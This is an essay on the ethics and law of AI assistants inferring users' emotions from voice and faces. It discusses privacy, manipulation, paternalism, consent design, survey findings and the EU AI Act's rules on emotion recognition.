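The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends reticence in his essay "Concealment and Exposure" (1998). He calls managing what appears on the surface "the constant work of human life". In one of his examples, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *What Virtue Privacy?*, two writers meet at a party after one has published a hostile review of the other's book. Both know about the review, and they talk stiffly about real estate. If either mentioned the review, they would have to fight about it there and then. Nagel thinks leaving things unacknowledged lets people deal with each other without first settling everything that divides them. He also thinks people need to be able to go through some parts of life, such as grief, rage and the fear of death, without thinking that others are watching.

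Keeping quiet about an inference is not enough to respect a user's autonomy. Tact works between Nagel's writers because both know about the review and each can guess what the other is thinking. A user who doesn't know that the assistant has inferred their grief has no part in such an understanding, and may go on acting cheerful as if the grief were still hidden.

The economist Robin Hanson, who writes Overcoming Bias, suspects that privacy mainly serves hypocrisy by letting people escape norms they endorse for others. He argues that the conflicts Nagel wants to avoid mostly come from those norms. John Gardner's review of *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays* notes that appeals to privacy have also masked grotesque abuses, a point Nagel accepts. These are good objections to hiding an affair or mistreatment, but weaker objections to hiding a feeling, because someone who conceals a low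 mood usually isn't escaping a rule they impose on others. Hanson also allows that privacy can protect people from norms that are too strict. A rule that staff must always seem cheerful is plausibly one such norm.

*Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* separates the fear that others will use information against someone from a pure interest in concealment, which it compares to the embarrassment people feel at being naked in front of strangers, even when nothing follows from it. If a company promises that nobody will ever use its estimate of a user's mental state against the user, it addresses only the fear. The pure interest in concealment is weaker, though, if no human ever sees the estimate and the software deletes it within seconds, much as many people would be willing to undress in front of a cat.

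### Manipulation and paternalism

An estimate of someone's mood helps anyone who wants to influence that person's behavior. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion openly removes every acceptable option but one. A manipulated person, by contrast, doesn't fully understand why they acted as they did. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness and often target a particular person, but this definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

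The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hiddenness is hard to define, because people are never aware of everything that influences them. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that are usually right. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet understand roughly who put it there and why, even if they know nothing about the psychology of disgust. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to add the pictures so that smokers would drink instead, those assumptions would be false and the influence would be hidden. Few people buying groceries through a kitchen assistant would assume that its suggestions depended on a tremor in their voice.

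The definition has two problems. First, Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden. A model trained to increase sales might learn that offers work best after a flat "I'm fine", without anyone having planned this. Their broader notion of a *manipulative practice*, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, could still cover the company if it should have foreseen what the model would learn. Second, an assistant could say openly, "You sound low, so here's 20% off chocolate." This isn't manipulation on their definition because nothing is hidden, but it still takes advantage of the user's low mood, so disclosure can't be the only safeguard.

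Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) for the idea of a realm that authorities should leave individuals to regulate themselves. Mill thought advice could be offered to a person, "even obtruded on him", provided that the person remained the final judge. By this standard, an assistant that detects anger may ask whether the user wants to wait before sending an email to their boss, but may not secretly delay it, even if the user really is angry and the email is a mistake. If the user had earlier asked the assistant to hold any angry emails for ten minutes, the delay would carry out their own decision. A threat to the user's life would make Mill's rule much harder to apply.

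### The argument for affective sovereignty

In a 2026 paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, Kim proposed *affective sovereignty*, a right to remain the ultimate interpreter of one's own emotions. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim's account of how the idea arose, describes the worry that a system's label could begin to outrank the person's own. Transparency isn't enough to prevent this, because learning that a system has labelled you "anxious" doesn't give you the power to answer that you were tired.

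Kim defended the right on ethical grounds. Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement, starting with an unusual definition. The meaning of an emotional expression $x$ is the set of probabilities that a randomly chosen annotator, following fixed instructions, would give it each possible label:

$$\theta_c(x) = \Pr(\text{annotator gives label } c \text{ to } x)$$

Suppose five annotators label a message, and two choose "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". Inoshita calls the uncertainty about the probabilities of these labels reducible, because asking more people would give a better estimate. But if the population really is split between "confused" and "disappointed", the uncertainty about which label is right is irreducible, because adding annotators won't produce a single answer.

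One way to measure the split is the chance that two random annotators would disagree, $D = 1 - \sum_c \theta_c^2$. Inoshita proves that small samples make $D$ look too low on average. For this measure, the average result from $n$ annotators is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{D}_n] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) D$$

When people split evenly between two labels, $D$ is 0.5, but estimates from five annotators would average 0.4. A model that confidently outputs "confused" may therefore have predicted the most popular label without reflecting how much people disagree.

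Inoshita then adds a moral premise, the Principle of Interpretive Non-Delegation: if a system can't in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as authoritative about that quantity. For example, nobody should use a scale that measures to the nearest gram to settle an argument over half a gram. The person who has the emotion gets the final say because they know its context best, and because wrong labels from outside can distort how people understand themselves.

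Inoshita is right that a model's confidence doesn't show that it has captured everything an expression could mean. The rest of the argument has three problems.

The first is that "in principle" is too strong. It follows from the formula that multiplying the result by $n/(n-1)$ removes the average error. Five votes would still give a very noisy estimate, particularly with more than twenty labels to choose from, but five hundred would give a good one. A developer could also train a model to report that annotators would split evenly, and that model would have recovered the quantity Inoshita considers unrecoverable.

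The second problem is that the probabilities describe annotators' judgments. Annotators may disagree about the face of someone who knows she is furious. If she hides her anger well, they may all agree that she is calm. In that case the irreducible part is close to zero, and Inoshita accepts that a measuring system may have limited authority. Under this argument, the people who are best at concealing their feelings get the least protection.

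Finally, the user can't recover the annotators' probabilities either, so if the principle disqualifies the machine, it seems to disqualify the user too. Inoshita, following Moran, answers that the user's authority is procedural. It is the standing to put a feeling in context and take responsibility for the result, and it doesn't depend on accurate measurement. This view is reasonable, but it would apply just as well if the machine measured perfectly, so the argument no longer depends on the limits of measurement.

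Kim (2026), in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, welcomes Inoshita's argument but warns against making it the only foundation. Kim holds that even if a future system were reliable enough to justify a question, a warning or some limited action, it wouldn't gain authority over what a person's emotions mean. In a related article, Kim asks who has the authority to make an inference decisive, which is a different question from whether the inference is accurate.

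This version is more defensible, but "sovereignty" over one's own feelings doesn't settle whether a system may act on what it observes. A driver can have the final say on whether she feels tired or bored, and her car may still be right to sound an alarm when her eyes close.

### What better accuracy would change

A more accurate assistant mislabels fewer people, but it also exposes more of those who want to keep their mental state private. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 100 of whom were depressed, software with the error rates in the Kintsugi study flagged 71 depressed users and 234 others. If 40 of the depressed users wanted to keep their condition private, the software would flag about 28 of them. A model with 95% sensitivity and specificity would wrongly flag only 45 people, but it would expose 38 of those 40.

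| Objection | Effect of better accuracy |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives people false labels | Becomes weaker |
| It reveals feelings they chose to hide | Becomes stronger |
| A seller can exploit a weak moment | Becomes stronger |
| It overrides choices for the user's own good | Remains, though the override may do more good |
| Its label outranks the person's own | Remains, and people may defer to it more |

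Criticism based only on today's error rates therefore mostly won't apply to a much better model, but a developer who answers every criticism with a better benchmark score has addressed only the first row.

### Four cases

A user preparing for an interview reads out an answer and asks, "How do I sound?" Answering supports the user's self-authorship because it helps them manage how they come across. The best reply describes the voice and how it might come across to a listener, such as "You spoke quietly and paused before each figure, which could sound unsure." Saying "You're anxious" would be a claim about the person, which the user didn't ask for. The request also covers only the rehearsal, so it doesn't give the assistant permission to comment on the user's voice at dinner later that week or to store an anxiety score.

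In the second case, an assistant detects a tired voice and speaks more slowly without asking or telling the user. This is silent adaptation, but people do the same for each other without thinking about it, and slower speech doesn't change the user's choices. The main risk is that the assistant repeats a mistake, such as talking down every day to someone whose speech is slow after a stroke. That person needs to be able to say "talk normally" once and have the assistant remember it. It would be more serious if the assistant also withheld news of an overdue bill because the user sounded tired. That would be paternalism, because the assistant would be controlling what the user knew when making a decision.

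The third assistant says "You seem depressed" without any prompting. It is being open and may be trying to help, and a user who has not recognised their own depression might be grateful. But Nagel's point about acknowledgement applies fully, because the user must now confirm it, deny it or lie, perhaps with their children at the table. The remark also sounds like a diagnosis, and a voice isn't enough to establish one. "How have you been lately?" would let the user decide how much to say. Rejecting the label helps only if the assistant accepts "No, I was tired" and doesn't treat the denial as another symptom. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, because the inference may already have changed how the user sees themselves, as *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* argues.

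The last assistant waits for a low mood and then makes a sales offer. A report of something similar caused a scandal in 2017. An Australian newspaper said a leaked Facebook document described how the company could detect when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", and how advertisers could use those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering tools to target people this way. Susser and colleagues consider the practice, as described, undoubtedly manipulative because it is hidden, targets individuals and deliberately exploits a vulnerability, but they leave open whether Facebook did it.

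Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation can advance a person's interests and still deprive them of authorship over the decision. A discounted meditation course might do a user good, for example, but the user thinks they bought it because it looked useful and doesn't know that the offer would not have appeared on a better day.

| Case | Did the user invite it? | Does the user know? | Whose interest does it serve? | Can the user correct it? |
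|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I sound?" | Yes | Yes | The user's | Yes |
| Slower speech | No | Perhaps, if they notice | The user's | Yes, if the assistant follows the instruction |
| "You seem depressed" | No | Yes | Probably the user's | Yes, but only after the exposure |
| Timed sales offer | No | No | Mainly the seller's | No |

Whether the user invited the reading matters most for control over their inner life, because a user who asks has chosen to reveal something. Control over their choices depends more on whether the assistant discloses the reading and whose interest it serves. Disclosure can even make matters worse, since the open remark about depression intrudes more than the unannounced change of pace. Slower speech and the timed offer are both uninvited and unexplained, but differ mainly in their purpose and their effect on the user's decisions. The user can't tell the purpose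 from how the assistant sounds. If the company had trained the assistant to slow down because it had found that slower speech kept tired people talking for longer, the second case would be much closer to the fourth.

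## What would meaningful consent look like?

Someone who turns on a voice assistant has agreed to let a company process their speech so that it can answer them, but not necessarily to let it estimate their mood. When an assistant is always listening, all five conditions that doctors and researchers set for valid consent are hard to meet: the person must have the relevant information, understand it, agree freely, agree to something specific, and be able to change their mind later.

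### Five conditions

To consent, users first need to know that software is estimating their mood and who receives the estimate. A light beside the microphone shows only that the device is recording. The developer of a model that processes audio directly may not know how the model responds to a user's tone, and would have to test it before giving users an accurate description.

Information only helps users consent if they take it in. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that she doubts people understand enough about AI to consent meaningfully. She also said that they face long terms and can't choose which parts to accept. A short explanation would help if it covered the system's errors. Users would learn more from "It guesses your mood, and it is often wrong" than from ten pages on data processing.

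People agree freely only if they can refuse without losing something they need. Call-centre workers whose employer analyses their voices may have to choose between accepting the analysis and looking for another job. Workers studied in *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) saw such software as surveillance that would force them to act cheerful whatever they felt. The pressure is milder at home, but a blind user who relies on speech can't easily refuse voice analysis if the only alternative is typing.

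Consent must also be specific to each use. A user who would like the assistant to reply more gently after a bad day may not want it to keep a log of their bad days, let alone message their sister about them.

When a user withdraws consent, a company can stop making estimates immediately and delete a log within days. Removing that person's recordings from a model already trained on them is much harder, and if the assistant has already messaged the user's sister, nobody can make her forget what it said. The harder a use is to undo, the stronger the case for asking for separate consent to it beforehand.

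### Agreeing to be heard and agreeing to be assessed

People often can't foresee what software will conclude from what they say. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an assistant's memory of what a user told it from its inferences about things the user never stated. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her health, her job or her relationship with her manager, but a language model could guess at all three.

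Meaningful consent is harder with voices, because people can reread an email before sending it but can't inspect the tremor in their own speech. Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* cites a study in which people considered phone sensor data fairly harmless, apparently because they struggled to see how it could reveal their emotions. Permission to collect data is therefore weak evidence of what people would think of the conclusions drawn from it.

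Monteiro and colleagues tested how people react to the conclusions an AI tool draws about them. Their tool drew inferences from people's exported ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 of these inferences. Each person chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the tool added others that it flagged as especially sensitive. The inferences came from text, so the results may not hold for faces or voices.

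Comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5, and people reported more interest than distress. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for the 12 they found intrusive but had expected. The numbers are small and the inferences differed in content, but the difference suggests that advance warning could make some intrusions easier to accept.

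Greater accuracy might not make people much more comfortable. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.263 between how accurate people thought an inference was and how comfortable they were with it. In the ChatGPT study, people were uncomfortable with 22 inferences because they were wrong, and with another 15 that were right. One participant accepted that an inference about how she planned things was accurate, but couldn't see the point of the system inferring it.

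A company can't list every future inference on a consent form, because later models may infer new things from old recordings. But it can limit the uses it asks about and delete the recordings soon after each conversation so they can't be reanalysed later. Who receives an inference also matters. Participants' average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other companies' software used it to act for them.

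### Kintsugi's "invisible" software

Kintsugi's depression software shows how far ordinary use can be from these conditions. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2025) lists a presentation by Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, in the open public hearing on November 6. Her slides, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describe a patient talking normally on a telehealth or care-management call while the software "runs quietly in the background". It analyses 20 seconds of sound and gives the clinician a cue to explore further. Chang called this "frictionless" and "invisible to the patient".

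The slides describe no consent step. "Invisible" may only have meant that the patient has nothing extra to do, and the clinician who gets the cue would presumably ask the patient about it. A clinic could have added its own consent step, but the usual notice that "this call may be recorded" wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't mention an assessment for depression.

Chang had a serious argument for making the software effortless. According to the slides, fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include mental health screening, so many depressed patients go unnoticed. The software would give no result for 35% of patients, but getting one for the other 65% would still be a huge increase in screening.

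That argument still applies if patients are told about the software and can refuse it. If a third refused and the software gave a result for 65% of the rest, about 43% of all patients would get one, more than ten times the current share. Those who refused might include some of the people most in need of help, which is a real drawback. A clinician could still ask them how they were, and they could decide what to answer.

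Telling patients that their voices will be analyzed needn't invalidate the test. Participants in the published Kintsugi study filled in a depression questionnaire just before recording their voices, so they had some idea of what the recording was for. If knowing about the analysis changes how people speak, the study's results may not apply to covert use, which it didn't test.

A clinician could explain the essentials in under half a minute:

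> Software can check your voice on this call for signs of depression. It may use your words as well as your tone. It makes mistakes, and most people it flags aren't depressed. I'll see the result and talk to you about it. You can say no, and your care won't change.

The sentence about flags would be true where one patient in ten is depressed, but a specialist clinic would need different wording. The patient should also hear whether the result goes into their medical record, whether an insurer can see it, and how long the company keeps the recording.

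### What people say they want

Many US adults want to be told when AI is used in their healthcare, even for routine tasks. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 81% wanted to be told if AI helped make a diagnosis, 72% if it took notes in the background, and 56% if it scheduled appointments. The survey also found that 63% wanted more say over whether their provider used AI at all, and that 46% didn't know whether a provider had ever used it. The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* describes a national survey from November 2025, which found that people wanted to give consent for clinical uses as well as be notified.

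Those surveys cover AI in general. Roemmich and Andalibi asked specifically about software that detects emotional states. They surveyed a nationally representative US sample of 300 people and a second sample of 385 people who belonged to ethnic or gender minorities or had experienced mental illness. Participants rated 56 scenarios from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). The scenarios covered two settings (work and health care), two sources of data (faces, or speech and text) and 14 purposes, such as early diagnosis or preventing self-harm.

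Average comfort was about 33 at work and 50 in health care, with almost no difference between the samples. Comfort was no higher even though participants were told to assume that they had consented and that nobody else would see the information. But they were also told that the employer or provider would keep it indefinitely, which may have lowered the scores. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 points.

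People were 3 to 5 points more comfortable with software analysing their speech and text than their faces. The survey combined words and tone, so it can't show whether people who would accept software reading their words would mind it analysing their tone. Trust mattered more. In the representative sample, people who trusted their employer 10 points more with sensitive information were about 5 points more comfortable. Purpose also mattered, and among the health care uses, people liked the idea of developing a therapy chatbot least.

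Roemmich and Andalibi collected these ratings in 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The University of Michigan School of Information's announcement *Feeling unheard* (2025) describes a later survey by Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber of nearly 600 people in the United States. Comfort was low in all 11 contexts, including cars, schools and children's toys, and was again highest in health care. The announcement says that minorities were less comfortable, but also that people of color were generally more comfortable than white people. The earlier survey is consistent with the second statement: in health care, Black participants were 7 to 11 points more comfortable than white participants. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that every marginalised group objects more, or that a group's average shows what one member wants.

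People's written answers help explain the low scores. Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues analysed what 395 US adults wrote about emotion AI in mental health care. In Roemmich and Andalibi's summary of the related answers, patients, particularly those with marginalised identities, worried about losing autonomy, access to care and their relationship with the clinician.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on AI assistants. In September 2025, it surveyed 530 people from 52 countries, who had just talked to several chatbots, about six ways an assistant could adapt to them. The table shows their average agreement, from 0 to 100, that each adaptation would be useful and that they would be comfortable with it.

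| What the assistant would learn from | Useful | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 77 | 77 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 74 | 75 |
| All past conversations | 71 | 62 |
| Age, gender or education | 64 | 60 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 56 | 47 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, by camera | 41 | 32 |

People preferred telling the assistant things to having it infer them. They were less comfortable with the camera than with any other option, including an assistant that adapted to their mental health. The survey didn't ask about tone of voice, and the participants were disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. The camera was also hypothetical, and people may object less once they have used one. But with average comfort at 32, developers have no good reason to assume that users would agree if asked.

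### People who can't consent in the usual way

Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to follow even a short explanation. If her daughter is her authorised representative, the daughter can give proxy consent. She should choose what her mother would have chosen or, if she can't tell, what is best for her mother. Proxy consent can justify a pain scan in a nursing home, where the score goes to someone who can treat the pain. It is a weaker basis for an assistant that reports loneliness to the family, because the daughter may be reassured by reports that her mother would have found humiliating.

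Even with proxy consent, the mother's own reactions still matter. If she turns away from the phone, the carer should normally stop and try again later. People who can't understand a privacy notice can often still answer a simple question. Most residents in the nursing-home study by van der Steen and colleagues could say whether they were in pain, and some could presumably also say whether they minded a camera. People in the early stages can record their wishes while they are able to.

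Children need a parent's permission, but that isn't enough for meaningful consent. A twelve-year-old may want to hide a crush or a quarrel from the same parent who pressed "agree", so permission to run the software shouldn't give the parent access to a record of the child's moods. Large majorities of the 2,068 UK adults surveyed by Bakir, Laffer and McStay (2024) were concerned about manipulation through toys that respond to emotion. A small child can't recognise that a toy is using sadness to keep them playing. The safest default for toys and general assistants is not to estimate children's moods.

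Bystanders haven't consented to being analysed. Abhinav Dhall of Monash University told Information Age that AI may analyse a conversation between two people when only one of them has enabled the feature or even noticed it. The lawyer James Patto compared AI summaries of email to spam filters, which scan messages without every sender's permission. The comparison is reasonable for a summary, which helps the recipient deal with a message that the sender chose to send. It works less well for an estimate that a visiting friend is depressed, because that creates new information that the friend didn't choose to share.

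A home assistant could protect visitors by checking whether each voice matches the enrolled user's and discarding the rest before analyzing mood. It wouldn't need to identify the visitors, though it would sometimes mistake a brother's voice for the user's. Protecting bystanders from smart glasses is harder because the glasses go wherever their wearer does. A recording light shows that the camera is on but not that the glasses are inferring emotions, and few people would interrupt a conversation to ask. Glasses that don't estimate other people's emotions would avoid the problem.

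A user who can normally decide for themselves can't weigh a list of options while sobbing or having a panic attack, and may agree to anything that makes the questions stop. A developer should therefore ask while the user is calm what they would want when distressed. Until the user has answered, the assistant can respond to what they say and to crying that anyone in the room could hear. If they say "stop listening to my voice" in the middle of a panic attack, it should stop, even if they chose otherwise when calm.

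### DRIFT: making the system ask

Kim has tried to build the user's authority over their own emotions into the software. The proposal is called DRIFT, for Dynamic Risk and Interpretability Feedback Throttling. As Kim explains in *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, it starts from a loss, a number that the system tries to keep low, with three terms. One way to write it is

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_1 C_{\text{override}} + \lambda_2 P_{\text{manipulation}}$$

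The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. The second penalizes contradicting what the user says they feel, and the third penalizes coercing or deceiving them through their emotions. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the last two terms count.

Suppose a user says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, and the system estimates a 70% chance that the user is distressed. In this made-up example, a wrong reading has a harm score of 1, asking a question has a score of 0.4, and contradicting the user has a score of 2 after weighting. The system isn't manipulating the user.

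| Response | Cost without the override term | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the user as distressed | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Accept "I'm fine" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Adding the override term changes the response with the lowest expected loss from treating the user as distressed to asking the user. If the estimated chance of distress were only 30%, accepting the user's answer would have an expected loss of 0.3, and the system wouldn't need to ask.

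While the system is running, DRIFT checks each decision to see whether the system is too uncertain, whether the action would break a rule or one of the user's stated preferences, and whether the action looks coercive. If a decision fails any of these checks, the user can confirm, correct or decline the system's reading. A machine-readable "contract" stores the rules, such as where the system may not infer emotions, which emotions it may ask about, and how often it may interrupt.

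Kim has tested DRIFT only in simulations. Over ten runs, it lowered the Interpretive Override Score from 32.4% to 14.1% on average. The rate of repeated mistakes after a correction fell from 36.4% to 13.2%. The tradeoff was that the system deferred about 70% of decisions to the user, which Kim regards as respect rather than a flaw. A study with 48 people is planned but hasn't taken place.

The main result is hard to interpret because Kim defines the score in two ways. In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, it measures how often the system contradicts what the user reports, so answering "I'm fine" with "No, you're upset" counts against the system. In *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, it is the share of turns in which the system interprets an emotion before the user has done so, so opening with "You seem upset" counts against it. The essays also give different explanations for the same fall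 in the score. One essay attributes it to DRIFT with its policy rules, and the other to a notification and an opt-out.

Some of the improvement could come simply from deferring more often. If the score counts all turns and the original system never deferred, deferring at random 70% of the time would lower the score from 32.4% to 9.7%, which is better than DRIFT's. Random deferral wouldn't change the score if it counts only the turns in which the system gave a reading, and DRIFT's improvement would then be genuine. Comparing DRIFT with a system that defers equally often at random would help test this.

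If a system applies a penalty for overriding the user, other considerations can still outweigh that penalty. Suppose a wrong reading carried a penalty of 10 and the system couldn't ask. Treating the user as distressed would then carry a penalty of 5 and accepting their answer a penalty of 7, so the system would overrule them. Yet, as Inoshita points out, Kim holds that the person remains the final arbiter "even when predictive insight is strong". Guaranteeing the user the last word would require a fixed rule rather than a penalty set by the developer.

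DRIFT also can't replace consent. The uncertainty gate works on an estimate the system has already made, so a user who didn't want to be assessed already has been by the time the system asks. The contract could switch inference off beforehand, but someone has to choose its default. And a model that goes straight from sound to speech may soften its reply without producing an estimate that a gate could stop.

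Kim also points out that the override score doesn't detect when a chatbot interrupts a user's search for the right word. If someone says "it's heavy, or maybe just grey, I don't know", and the chatbot replies "So things feel heavy right now", it hasn't contradicted them, but it has ended that search. Kim cites research suggesting that the search itself helps people regulate their emotions. In a Stanford study of companion chatbots, 36.3% of the chatbots' messages restated what the user had said in more polished form.

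### A consent flow for "I'm fine"

A developer could meet most of the conditions with a few separate permissions, all off by default. The assistant would offer them after the user had tried it for a few days, not on the screen that requests microphone access.

| Permission | What it allows | How long the estimate lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust | Speaking more slowly or gently | One reply |
| Ask | Checking how the user is | Until the conversation ends |
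| Remember | Comparing this week with last week | 30 days, or until the user deletes it |
| Tell | Contacting a person the user has named | The user approves each message |

The camera would have its own set of switches. Training future models on the recordings would need a separate permission, because training is hard to undo. The assistant would not offer the option of using inferred mental states to time sales offers, since users gain little from it. Before turning anything on, the user would hear one sentence about what the software does and one about how often it is wrong.

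Suppose the user has allowed only "Ask", and says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. A light of a different colour from the microphone light shows that the software is estimating mood, and a blind user can choose a short sound instead. The assistant asks, "Anything you'd like to talk about, or shall we get on with dinner?" This question doesn't name a feeling, so it is less likely to suggest one to the user. If the user asks why it asked, the assistant explains that their voice sounded flat and it guessed they might be upset.

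If the user says "I'm just tired", the assistant accepts the answer, discards its guess and doesn't ask again that evening. If the user says "Forget that", it deletes the recording and the guess, including any copies on the company's servers, and then confirms the deletion. "Stop reading my voice" turns off every permission at once. The assistant asks for permission again whenever an update lets it infer something new.

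A user who refuses everything still gets spoken answers, at the same price and with the same features. The assistant can still respond to their words, including when they say they have been crying. With a cascade, the developer can leave out the sound. With a model that processes audio directly, the developer would have to check that the user's tone doesn't change the reply, since it could do so even if the estimate is hidden. If it does, the user needs a mode that works from a transcript, like the Standard mode that OpenAI is about to retire.

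## What do laws forbid, permit and require?

None of the laws below requires a consent flow as detailed as that one, and they differ on whether software should estimate people's mental states. The European Union (EU) bans employers from using AI to infer from a worker's voice that she is sad, but the ban doesn't cover inferring that she is in pain. Illinois prohibits therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions, while China requires companies that run companion apps to respond when they find a user in an extreme emotional state.

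### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets this definition in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

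In the AI Act, biometric data includes facial expressions, posture, voice, heartbeats and typing rhythm, but not written text. If a user types "I've been crying all week", software that infers sadness from the typing rhythm is using biometric data, but software that infers it from the words is not. An assistant that discards the audio of speech and analyses only the transcript would probably count as reading text, but the emotion recognition chapter of the Commission's guidance doesn't mention transcripts, and its example of text is a written article.

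The Commission also distinguishes detecting a movement or sound from drawing conclusions about it. Software counts as emotion recognition if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only registers a smile, a frown or a raised voice. Software that finds someone "showing an angry attitude" also counts, so developers can't avoid the definition by calling the result an attitude. In the terms used earlier, the definition covers labelling and attribution but not detection.

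Recital 18, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition. PainChek's face scan therefore isn't emotion recognition under the Act, although it looks for a lowered brow, which an emotion classifier might use as a sign of anger.

The scientific case for treating pain differently from emotion is weaker than the Act's distinction implies. Recital 44 bases the Act's caution about emotion on "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Those are three of the four tests in the review by Barrett and colleagues, which the Commission cites. But reading pain from faces has similar problems. Volunteers' faces showed pain only about 30% of the time during painful heat, and many of the same movements occur in disgust.

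There is a good argument for applying the pain exclusion to a scan in a nursing home. Carers need some way to notice pain in people who can't report it, and researchers can at least check pain against a known stimulus. But the exclusion also applies outside nursing homes. A warehouse could film its workers to estimate their back pain without breaching the ban on inferring emotions at work, though it would still have to satisfy data protection law.

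Models that go straight from sound to speech are hard to classify because the definition depends on a system's purpose. If a model answers more gently when a user's voice shakes, and nobody designed it to, its developer can argue that inferring emotion isn't the model's purpose. But a footnote in the guidelines suggests that a product's *capability* to infer emotions may be enough to meet the definition when a company puts it on the market. If only purpose counts, a company that studies how its model responds to tone and advertises the result takes on more duties than one that never checks.

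### The ban at work and in schools

Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for consent. The Commission says the ban addresses the imbalance of power in these settings. That imbalance is also why an employee's consent may not be freely given.

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include home offices, vehicles, volunteers, self-employed people and job applicants. Its examples show how much depends on whose emotions the software infers, and why:

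| Use of AI | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its staff's anger | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | No |
| Software infers the emotional tone of a team's video calls | Yes |
| A school requires students to use a language app that infers emotions | Yes |
| Someone chooses such an app for themselves, outside any school | No |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout or depression | Yes |
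| Software monitors a driver's fatigue | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| An employer measures anxiety in staff who handle dangerous chemicals | No, if the anxiety creates a specific danger |

A phone call includes both the customer's voice and the employee's, so a call centre would have to make sure its software analyses only the customer's voice. Staff may use such software on themselves for training, provided the results are never shared with the people who decide on promotions and don't affect the working relationship in any other way.

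The medical exception is narrow. Therapeutic uses require a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. Monitoring general well-being, motivation or stress doesn't count as a medical use. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer can't use it to prevent theft. Under either exception, the employer must consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and that method would often be asking the employee.

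Depression is hard to classify under these rules. The Commission states that the ban covers AI intended to detect depression at work. But it also states that identifying whether someone is sick isn't emotion recognition, and depression is an illness. The Commission might answer that such software diagnoses depression by first inferring the person's mood, but a neural network like Kintsugi's can learn to match voices with questionnaire scores without estimating any emotion. A vendor could make this argument in court, but an employer who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

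The exception covers AI that helps employees with autism, and the Commission suggests that such systems could help them understand their colleagues' emotions. The software would then analyse the colleagues' faces for the employee's benefit. The colleagues may have no medical need and may not want an AI to interpret their expressions, but the guidelines don't discuss their interests.

### Notice, high-risk rules and sales in the rest of the EU

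Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally lawful, but Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires whoever deploys such a system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The article does not require their consent.

The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The EU amended the Act in July and gave companies with older systems for generating images, sound or text until December 2 to mark their output as artificial. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this delay doesn't extend to the other transparency duties. The Commission published draft guidelines on those duties at about the same time, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

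The Act also classes lawful emotion recognition systems as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. An assistant launched in mid-2027 could therefore avoid the rules as long as its developer made no significant design changes. Voice assistants change often, as with the replacement of ChatGPT's voice modes, but companies and regulators may disagree about which updates are significant.

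These rules leave companies a good deal of room to use inferred emotions in selling. The Commission says the workplace ban doesn't cover companies that infer customers' emotions through voice assistants to personalise advertising. Other parts of the Act ban manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

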